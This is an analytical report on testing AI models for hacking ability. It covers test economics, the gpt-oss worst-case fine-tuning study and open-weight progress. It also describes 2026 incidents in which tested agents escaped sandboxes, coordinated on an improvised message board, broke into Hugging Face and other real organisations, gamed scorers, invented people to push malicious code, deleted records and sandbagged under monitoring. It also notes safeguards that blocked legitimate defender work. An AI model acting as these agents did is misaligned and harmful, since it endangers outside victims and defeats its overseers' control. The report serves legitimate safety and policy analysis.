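If the model is 95% likely to be dangerous before testing, a perfect test saves 0.5. A lab that trusted the imperfect test would be far worse off than if it had never tested, because after a reassuring result there would still be about a 79% chance that the model was dangerous. A sensible lab would add the safeguards whatever the result, so the imperfect test would have zero value.

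To see where the imperfect test stops being useful, let p be the chance of danger and m the share of dangerous models that the test misses. The average cost of relying on the test is:

10p(1 − m) + 100pm = 10p + 90pm

The test helps only if the expected loss from relying on it is lower than 10, the loss from always using safeguards, and lower than 100p, the expected loss from never using them, where p is the chance that the model is dangerous. If the test misses one fifth of dangerous models, that loss is 28p, so the test stops helping once p exceeds about 36%. If p is 95%, the test helps only if it misses fewer than about 0.6% of dangerous models.

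Evaluators may struggle to keep the miss rate low as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection. This does not mean Astra underperforms when nobody asks it to. But if more capable models are also better at hiding their abilities, tests will become less reliable as the chance of danger rises.

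The saving also has to exceed the cost and risk of the test. Computing time is a minor part of this, but an accident could matter much more. If an accident would cost 50, a 4% chance of one adds 2 to the expected cost, more than the 1.6 that the imperfect test saves. A perfect test would still be worthwhile at a 4% risk, but not above 14%.

### When the danger is no longer in doubt

The example supports an objection to further testing. Frontier models are now much closer to the second row of the table than the first. OpenAI has already classified Astra as Critical, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, won every run on AISI's hardest range. Nobody needs another test to know that the next model in the series should have safeguards. Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale, so a higher score could not move a model to a stricter level.

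A lab that already knows a model is dangerous does not need a test to decide whether to use safeguards, but a test can help it decide how strong they should be. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be moderate or severe. Basic safeguards cost 10 and stop only the moderate danger, while strong safeguards cost 25 and stop both. If the basic safeguards fail, the harm costs another 100. Without a test, the lab should choose the strong safeguards, at a cost of 25. With a perfect test, it would need them only half the time, so the average cost would fall to 17.5, a saving of 7.5.

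The test still has to be accurate. If it classified a fifth of the severe cases as moderate, the average loss would rise to 26, and the lab would do better to skip the test and use strong safeguards every time.

Safeguards that are too strong also cause problems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted its limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own weaknesses. OpenAI has also warned that its monitoring may interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to security. Measuring the danger better could help a lab avoid some of these problems.

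Supporters of testing also point out that the results warn the people who protect computer systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. The August 7 announcement gave defenders almost four weeks' notice before Astra's release. The example above leaves out this benefit because most of it goes to people outside the lab.

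A general warning that a model can break into hardened systems may persuade a hospital to install updates faster, but the hospital still won't know which flaw to fix. Privately reporting a specific flaw to the software's maker is more useful. General warnings also become less useful with repetition. After Astra, defenders who hear that the next model is also Critical will learn little they didn't already expect.

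### Presuming danger without testing

A lab could skip full-strength tests, assume that every new frontier model is dangerous, and guard it accordingly. In the first example, this policy results in a loss of 10 every time. When the chance of danger is above 10%, the lab can't do better without a test, so any test has to reduce the loss below 10. The policy also avoids accidents during hacking tests, and it works even if a model would deliberately underperform on them.

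In 2025, Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its next and most advanced model before it had established that the model needed them. The main concern was help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not hacking. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before they became necessary, and wanted to start improving them through use.

OpenAI took a similar approach to hacking later that year. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that the company was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels". The score of OpenAI's models on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for hacking, so the early preparation was sensible. But the presumption rested partly on test results,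 and OpenAI kept testing.

Presuming danger becomes wasteful if a lab does it for every model. A small model may have only a 2% chance of being dangerous. Using the figures from the first example, releasing it unguarded would cause an average loss of 2, while presuming danger would still cause a loss of 10. The lab would also have to decide how severe a danger to presume. If it always assumed the Critical level, even minor models would need strict isolation and monitoring throughout development.

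Simpler measurements could reduce the number of models that need full-strength tests. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies start with the amount of computing power used in training, then compare the model's general abilities with those of a reference model. A lab could presume that a new model is dangerous if it matches or exceeds one already known to be dangerous, and reserve full-strength tests for uncertain cases. It would still have to test its safeguards, but it could do much of that on the model as released, without building a version that never refuses.

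Presuming danger is harder to defend when the safeguards are costly. A lab that delays a release without evidence of danger may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't delay, and it will find it harder to persuade governments or other labs to act than if it had a published test result to show them. These problems matter less if every lab has to presume danger, but at present each company largely decides for itself. For a direct successor to Astra, presuming danger is the better starting point, and a full-strength test is worth its risks only if the result could change how the lab protects the model or what it tells defenders.

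## Whether testing reveals a danger or adds to it

Defenders of elicitation often say that a test only measures an ability the model already has. Most full-strength tests do leave the model itself no more dangerous than before. But testers may also train the model further, give more people access to it, or build exercises and tools that others could use, all of which can add danger even when the test goes as planned.

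### Training a model to hack

Further training carries the most obvious risk because it produces a model that did not exist before. Of all AI testing, it most closely resembles the disputed kind of gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. How much danger it adds depends on where a model's hacking skill comes from. If most of it comes from general training in coding, extra practice at hacking will change little.

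Accounts differ on whether Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that it did not, and that the model's skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behavior. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) hypothesizes that Anthropic included cyberattacks in the model's reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's later models provide better evidence on this question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company did not specifically train that model for cyber tasks. Quartz (2026) reported that Opus 5 still found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time in one of Anthropic's tests, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Opus 5 was much worse at turning the flaws into working exploits, succeeding in 4 challenges compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

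In another test, Anthropic gave each model 250 trials at turning crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. onyxdigital's *It was in the system card* collected the results:

| Model | Working exploits | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 22 | 8.8% |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 88.4% |

Anthropic had also held back cyber training from Opus 4.8, so the rise from 8.8% to 52.4% probably came from general improvement. A lab therefore can't keep a model from learning to hack by leaving hacking out of its training. The remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that targeted training matters for exploitation, and SecurityWeek noted that Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate. But the two models may differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of what such training adds.

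While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic also experimented with ways to selectively reduce the model's cyber skills. The finished model was worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in hacking ability came from those experiments.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published an estimate of how dangerous malicious users could make its open-weight model gpt-oss. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker would retrain the model, so they retrained it themselves before the release.

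The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. They then used reinforcement learning to improve its hacking, training it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line, standard hacking tools and a web browser. They blocked websites that contained solutions and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

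The training achieved little. On the professional challenges, the retrained model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High level for hacking, did at least as well as the retrained model on every cyber test. On five simulated networks, all the models scored zero unless the researchers gave them hints.

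Wallace and colleagues also tried training the model on successful attacks by a stronger OpenAI model, and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. They estimated from the trend in repeated attempts that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

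Removing the refusals made no difference to the hacking scores because the original model had never refused the cyber tests. The browser did not help much either. The retrained model did not use it in 74% of cases, and browsing contributed to progress in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up too soon.

The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. They were good evidence that the model was behind the frontier in hacking, but weaker evidence that it would add nothing to what attackers could already download. Wallace and colleagues compared its biological abilities with those of three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but compared its cyber abilities only with o3's. The simulated networks were also too hard to show whether training had helped. The researchers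 acknowledged that their training set was small and contained no real zero-days, and that better tools might have drawn out more ability.

This kind of study is easiest to justify before an open release. Once OpenAI published gpt-oss, anyone with enough money and skill could have retrained it the same way, so the study added little to what the release made possible. OpenAI also kept the retrained version private. If a lab retrained a closed model this way, it would create a more dangerous version that outsiders could otherwise get only by stealing the original and retraining it themselves.

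### How far open-weight models have come

The reassuring result of 2025 no longer holds for open-weight models. In July 2026, the British institute UK AISI and its US counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). It completed The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, in 1 of 10 attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. TechInformed later confirmed that Moonshot had released the model's weights. Kimi K3 still trailed the best closed models. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5.

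In August, another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gave the company's comparison with Mythos 5:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

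The pattern resembles that of Opus 5, with near parity in finding flaws and a clear gap in exploiting them. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model shares a base with its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows a model's initial training on text. So the small gains from retraining gpt-oss do not show that retraining is harmless in general. General weaknesses held gpt-oss back, and newer models have fewer of them. However, Z.ai describes GLM-5.3's cyber abilities as emergent, so the model is not a clean test of what hacking practice alone can do.

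### Exercises, stolen files and know-how

A good hacking test is also a good training exercise, because it sets a clear goal and checks automatically whether the model has reached it. A lab can easily reuse one, as OpenAI did in its gpt-oss study when it took the 264 training challenges from the collection it had used to evaluate o3. A private set of tasks like Irregular's would be more valuable, because rival developers could not download it. Full records of successful attacks may also be useful, although OpenAI gained nothing from them in 2025.

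Labs can reduce this risk by keeping test tasks and records away from the teams that train models, and by guarding this material almost as closely as the model itself. The separation also keeps the test scores reliable.

Theft of a model's files would be worse, because the thief could run the model without monitoring and could not be banned. The gpt-oss study suggests that stealing a helpful-only copy instead of the standard model would save a skilled thief only a modest amount of work, since OpenAI removed the refusals quite easily. A version trained to hack would be a bigger loss. Testing also adds to the risk if it puts copies on more machines or gives more people access.

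Outside companies are one possible weak point. *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026), a summary by the consultancy SingerLewak, discussed reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview involving a third-party vendor. At the end of April, Anthropic had not named the vendor or explained what went wrong. Using a model without permission is less serious than stealing its files, but the case shows that a restricted release depends on the security of everyone with access.

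Know-how is harder to guard, since staff and contractors take it with them when they change jobs. Much of the basic knowledge is already public. The Princeton researchers, for example, described how to improve a hacking agent for less than $36. Detailed training methods are more sensitive. In the gpt-oss paper, Wallace and colleagues only outlined theirs and judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the help to attackers. That judgment was reasonable for a method that hardly worked, but a lab that found a much better one would have more reason to keep it private.

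### The argument for teaching agents to hack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that labs and defenders should go further and train models to attack. They base their case on the economics of crime. Sophisticated attacks used to take an expert weeks or months, so criminals saved them for valuable targets. An AI agent can try thousands of smaller targets cheaply and only needs to succeed occasionally.

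An attack is profitable on average when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost of the attempt. AISI put the cost of a long run on a simulated network at $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. If one such attack in a thousand succeeded against real companies, each success would cost $1,190 in model fees, which a criminal could make back from quite a small business.

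Zhuo and colleagues argue that safeguards cannot prevent this. Attackers can retrain an open-weight model, hide their intentions or split an attack into harmless-looking steps. Defenders therefore need agents that can attack their own systems first, and the paper makes three proposals for building them:

- **Better tests.** Researchers should build tests that cover every stage of an attack, including stages that existing ones leave out, such as combining several exploits and controlling a machine after breaking in.
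- **Trained agents.** Developers should train agents to find and exploit flaws, using cyber ranges as the training ground, instead of relying on general models that follow a workflow written by experts.
- **Containment.** Organisations should keep the attacking agents inside audited ranges, decide where each version may run according to its measured ability, and use what the agents learn to train defensive agents for release.

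Zhuo and colleagues also consider alternative views. Training a good hacking agent may be difficult, because data on real attacks is scarce and models are not used to specialist tools. Criminals may avoid agents that are unreliable or easy to detect. AI progress may also slow down. They answer that criminals have profited from unreliable tools before, such as early phishing kits, and that planning on progress stalling would be risky.

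Events have since strengthened those answers. The best CyberGym score in the paper, published in February, was 28.9%. Six months later, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%. Criminals and spies are also already using imperfect tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reported that researchers had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

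Better objections accept that dangerous agents are coming but doubt that training more of them is the right response. One follows from the paper's own criticism of existing safeguards. Zhuo and colleagues write that "even gated models can leak", yet their plan depends on keeping much more dangerous models behind a gate. They also want to release defensive agents that can find the cause of a flaw, an ability that is useful to attackers too. If attackers can retrain other open models, they could also retrain these agents.

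Opus 5 had no special cyber training, yet it found flaws about as often as Mythos 5, and defenders need to find flaws more than they need to exploit them. Exploits do help defenders prove that a flaw is real and help overworked software teams decide what to fix first. But defenders don't need an exploit for every flaw, so training models to exploit flaws seems to help attackers more than defenders.

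The break-in at Hugging Face offers the proposal some support. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, explains that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the malicious code it needed them to examine, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Safeguards can therefore obstruct defenders during an emergency. However, Hugging Face needed a model that would read attack code, and GLM-5.2, an ordinary open-weight model, was good enough. Giving trusted defenders better access to existing models would solve this problem without training new ones to attack.

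The proposals for better tests and strict containment are therefore stronger than the proposal for specially trained attackers. A lab could still justify such training, but it should first show that general models miss important flaws that a trained agent could find.

### What a few months are worth

The argument that restraint is pointless because others will soon build the same thing applies more to training and release than to testing. A lab that declines to test a model does not slow its rivals, and it knows less about its own product. But attackers may have to wait for an open-weight equivalent if the lab declines to train a model for hacking or restricts access to one that is already good at it.

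Estimates of that wait vary. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it at 6 to 7 months in its series *Open-weight models*. The two groups used different tests, so the later estimate does not mean the gap has widened. AISI also warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

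In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open models had already made it pointless to restrict Mythos. That was premature, because a month later the open model Kimi K3 failed to gain full control of the target program in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models managed it in 20 on average. But the closed models' advantage is shrinking. By late October, Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into exploits for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

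The gap may also be smaller than it looks for an attacker on a fixed budget, because AISI gave the models equal numbers of tokens rather than equal budgets. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could run DeepSeek about 45 times for the price of one Opus run. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, told Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, that cheaper models given more time can overtake the leading ones, an effect XBOW has seen in its own tests.

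Whether six months is useful depends on when defenders start preparing. Suppose they need D months to prepare for a new level of hacking ability, and attackers get it G months after the leading lab. If defenders start as soon as the lab discovers the ability, they are exposed for D − G months, or not at all if G is larger. If D is 12 and G is 6, the lab's restraint halves their exposure. If defenders start only when the open-weight model appears, they are exposed for the full 12 months, and the restraint has only postponed the danger.

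Early warning therefore matters as much as delay, and a lab can provide both by testing a model and holding back its release. Anthropic gave selected companies and more than 40 other organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their own software. It offered them $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source projects. That is a much better use of the time than simply keeping the model private. But a hospital with old equipment may still need years to prepare, so even a well-used lead would leave many organisations exposed, and the lead would disappear at once if someone stole the model.

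### Does this excuse the lab that goes first?

The argument that others will do it anyway fits a lab that is behind better than one that is ahead. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it could point to stronger closed models and to open-weight rivals that attackers could already use. A lab that trains the best hacking model cannot make that comparison. It decides when the ability first exists, and it is responsible at least for the harm that its decision brings forward.

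The leader may also be helping its followers to catch up. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. The Decoder suggested that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at building exploits. If safeguards kept exploits out of the stronger models' answers, Moonshot could not have trained on them. The evidence for this is still thin, but if it is right, a leader that withholds its exploit skills delays its rivals as well as itself, and the rivals' progress would be a poor reason to release those skills.

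The excuse also becomes weaker as developers repeat it. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could reach dangerous levels without any single release making much difference. If each new model is 5% more capable than the last by some measure, each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases capability has risen by about 63%.

A lab can still have a good reason to go first if it expects to protect more people during its lead than it endangers by creating the ability. To make that case, it would have to keep the model secure, give defenders specific help early, and show that a less dangerous model could not have done the same work. If a rival will probably catch up in six months, the work is more urgent, but the lab still has all of these duties.

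## How tests have harmed or targeted outsiders

Between January and July 2026, AI models being tested for hacking ability attacked real people and organisations that had no part in the tests. These incidents are the main evidence against the way labs now elicit that ability. Most public information about them comes from the organisations responsible for the tests, although outside researchers have examined the largest case.

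### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI wanted to measure the most that two of its models could do. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a piece of software and must build a working exploit for a particular vulnerability. OpenAI ran the test with the filters off. It intended each agent to work alone and to connect only to an internal service for installing software packages.

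The first warnings came from training runs unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach, and it tried unsuccessfully to get onto the internet through the package service. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the service to ask whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using what they had read on the message board. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access at about the same time.

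On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrative control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and on-call staff traced the activity to the test but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents continued for another week, until their activity took the service down late on 4 July. Responders discovered the takeover when they investigated on 5 July.

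OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But the leaders of the incident response did not yet realise that agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents regained internet access within about a day.

From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 parts of its production system, collected credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrative access to several groups of the company's machines within 13 hours of first running commands there. OpenAI also found that agents had used exposed logins to enter four accounts on other services.

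Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI was alerted by a different attack, in which agents gained high-level access to its own research systems. OpenAI did not know it was conducting the attack on Hugging Face until its staff connected the two events on 20 July. It went public on 21 July, by which time Hugging Face had already contained the attack.

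OpenAI admits that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI reached this conclusion after it understood the incident, and on 27 June an alert had reached the right people without stopping the test.

### What outside investigators found

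OpenAI let three researchers study the agents' behavior at its offices for six days. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

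Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had said in July that they did so to obtain the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they did not use it because they expected the scorer to check how they had got each answer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

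The agents' written reasoning also showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. They wrote that the work would help the other agents, and an agent that found hundreds of others already taking part had few cues to stop.

These findings have several limits. OpenAI restricted the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May warnings and the later attack on its own systems. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI's staff responded, so the only account of the decisions on 27 June and 7 July comes from OpenAI. The company could also remove non-public information from the published text, although the investigators said they had marked every removal that was important to their conclusions.

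Because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had faked as an experiment. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, because the investigators could check them against the message board, but their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

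### The AISI test

AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs.

The agents did not have to escape containment to reach the internet, because AISI had given them access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet.

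Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, which occurred in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with Sol. This gap may mean less than it appears to because the runs were not independent. One Mythos 5 agent did most of the damage and left accounts and files behind for others, and the Sol agent reused a login that another lab's agent had left in public.

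In the worst case, the agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project that it seems to have wrongly connected with its task. It invented people to vouch for the code, wrote to the project's maintainers, and edited its earlier posts when someone objected. A maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment, according to AISI's technical report, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). AISI has found no lasting harm, but admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

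AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. The team stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, much faster than OpenAI responded, but the activity had already been going on for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the test itself. AISI says the incident occurred "in a controlled evaluation", but this overstates its control, since agents were writing to strangers without anyone at AISI knowing.

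AISI had reason to expect trouble, because on 21 July it had published its finding of cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. It now says it once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and failed to revisit that judgment as models improved. Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and the disabled filters.

AISI stopped all related tests and cut off internal access to the most capable models. By 1 October it had tightened security enough to resume most of its work, but said more remained to be done. A follow-up on 23 October examined why Mythos 5 had attacked the open-source project. It treated the episode as both an oversight problem and an alignment failure, meaning that the model had not acted as its developers intended.

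### Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records. It began on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed involved break-ins at real organisations. The six runs made up three incidents, all in test environments that Irregular provided.

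The tests were capture-the-flag challenges. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and said that neither company had known about the connection. The models ran without the usual filters and monitoring but still had their safety training.

In one incident, a fictional company in the test shared its name with a real website. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour, and it used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was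 real.

Anthropic told Irregular and began notifying the three organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August it found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. This incident happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

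Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In a later, harsher assessment, Anthropic (2026) said that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless about possible harm. It also regretted having made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covered this assessment but still explained the incidents much as Anthropic had in July, saying that the environment had misled the model by accident, "and the model believed it".

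The evidence for this change came from rerunning parts of the incidents. Researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the signs of a real network clearer, then let the model continue. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it first looked, because the model continued the attack in most reruns. The assessment also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the company it attacked, which Anthropic's July post had not mentioned.

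Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, puts less weight on the models. It traces the problem to a single test scenario, in which a fictional company shared its name with a real domain, and to internet access that Irregular had unintentionally left on. It adds that the real site was poorly protected and that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model. CyberScoop based its headline, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, on this explanation.

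Anthropic said that its three July incidents came from three different scenarios and that only one involved the shared name, so the name does not explain them all. The open connection is the better common explanation, and it affected other labs too. OpenAI and Meta each disclosed in August that a model had attacked a real site during tests at Irregular. Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. According to press reports collected by Willison, Google had known since July and confirmed the break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google said that disclosure had been unnecessary because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company.

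### The cases side by side

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic, at Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find the most two models could do | Compare two cyber ranges | Measure models' skill at capture-the-flag challenges |
| Internet access | Package service only | Open on purpose | Open by mistake |
| Cyber filters | Off | Off | Off |
| Extent | About 700 agents joined the attack | 10 of 122 runs | 7 known runs |
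| Outside harm | Credentials, data and code taken from Hugging Face | Attempts on real people, no lasting harm found | Several organisations entered, data taken, records deleted |
| First noticed by | Hugging Face | AISI's security team | Anthropic, in old transcripts |
| Time until the tester noticed | 9 days from the start of the intrusion | Up to 3 days | Up to 7 months |

The tester's own security staff caught the activity in progress in only one of these cases. The delays suggest that labs that have searched less widely than Anthropic may have other, undiscovered incidents.

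### Did containment fail, or did elicitation?

Defenders of elicitation can reply that these failures were in containment rather than in the tests themselves, so labs should improve containment and keep testing. Anthropic takes a version of this view, believing that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

The reply works best for the incidents at Irregular, because those tests did not need the internet connection. It also works fairly well for AISI, which could have given its agents the tools they needed in advance. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. But AISI's later Zero Energy test produced some of the clearest evidence yet of what a model can do, even though its agents had no internet access. A lab should therefore have to explain what an open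 connection would add to a particular test.

OpenAI's case is harder because the company had restricted the network, and the agents got through using a previously unknown flaw. A lab runs a full-strength test to find out how well the model can break into systems, so it cannot be sure beforehand that its sandbox will hold. Better containment reduces the risk, but the lab has to build it for a stronger model than it expects.

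The disabled safeguards mattered in every case. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on its released model Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and OpenAI found that its own filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. However, the labs left such filters off as part of the elicitation, because filters that stop a model from hacking would also have stopped the tests.

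OpenAI had also left out protections that the measurement did not require it to remove, since they do not work by refusing to hack. Its coding product gives the model standing instructions to stay within bounds, and can have a second model review risky actions before they happen. In early experiments after the incident, the product's instructions and software cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99%. The second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tried. A lab could keep these protections during a hacking test, but it would have to check that they did not lower the score.

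The tasks were another cause, and the reply is weakest on this point. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible, since ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. If that is right, models must also have received credit for some tasks they had not solved as intended, so the defect that pushed agents towards cheating also made the scores less reliable.

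Agents at AISI and Irregular met similar obstacles. In several of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. At Irregular, Claude turned to real targets after failing to reach the simulated ones. Some AISI agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the range properly, so broken tasks do not explain every case. But testers can check that a task can be solved before giving it to thousands of agents.

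OpenAI found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. But testers need long runs to avoid under-elicitation, so in this respect good elicitation makes an accident more likely. A lab that extends its runs needs to tighten its containment at the same time.

The research model had also learned some of this behavior before the test began. OpenAI reviewed past training and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by copying hidden answers or tampering with their surroundings, and that this became more common as training went on. An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports the connection. Researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems to a greater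 degree than it had before that training.

OpenAI staff responded too slowly to stop a problem with their own test from reaching Hugging Face. They had seen unauthorised internet access in May, an attack on the package service in June and a full takeover of it on 5 July. Stopping the test at any of those points, and keeping it stopped until someone understood the agents' behaviour, would probably have prevented the intrusion. Instead, staff fixed the flaw that the agents had used and restarted the test, which gave the agents the same reasons to look for another flaw.

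The reply is right that containment failed and that closing a connection would have prevented several of the incidents, but it is wrong to assume that elicitation played no part. The testers chose the tasks, the long runs and the disabled protections, and these choices determined how hard the models tried to get past containment.

### What the organisations changed

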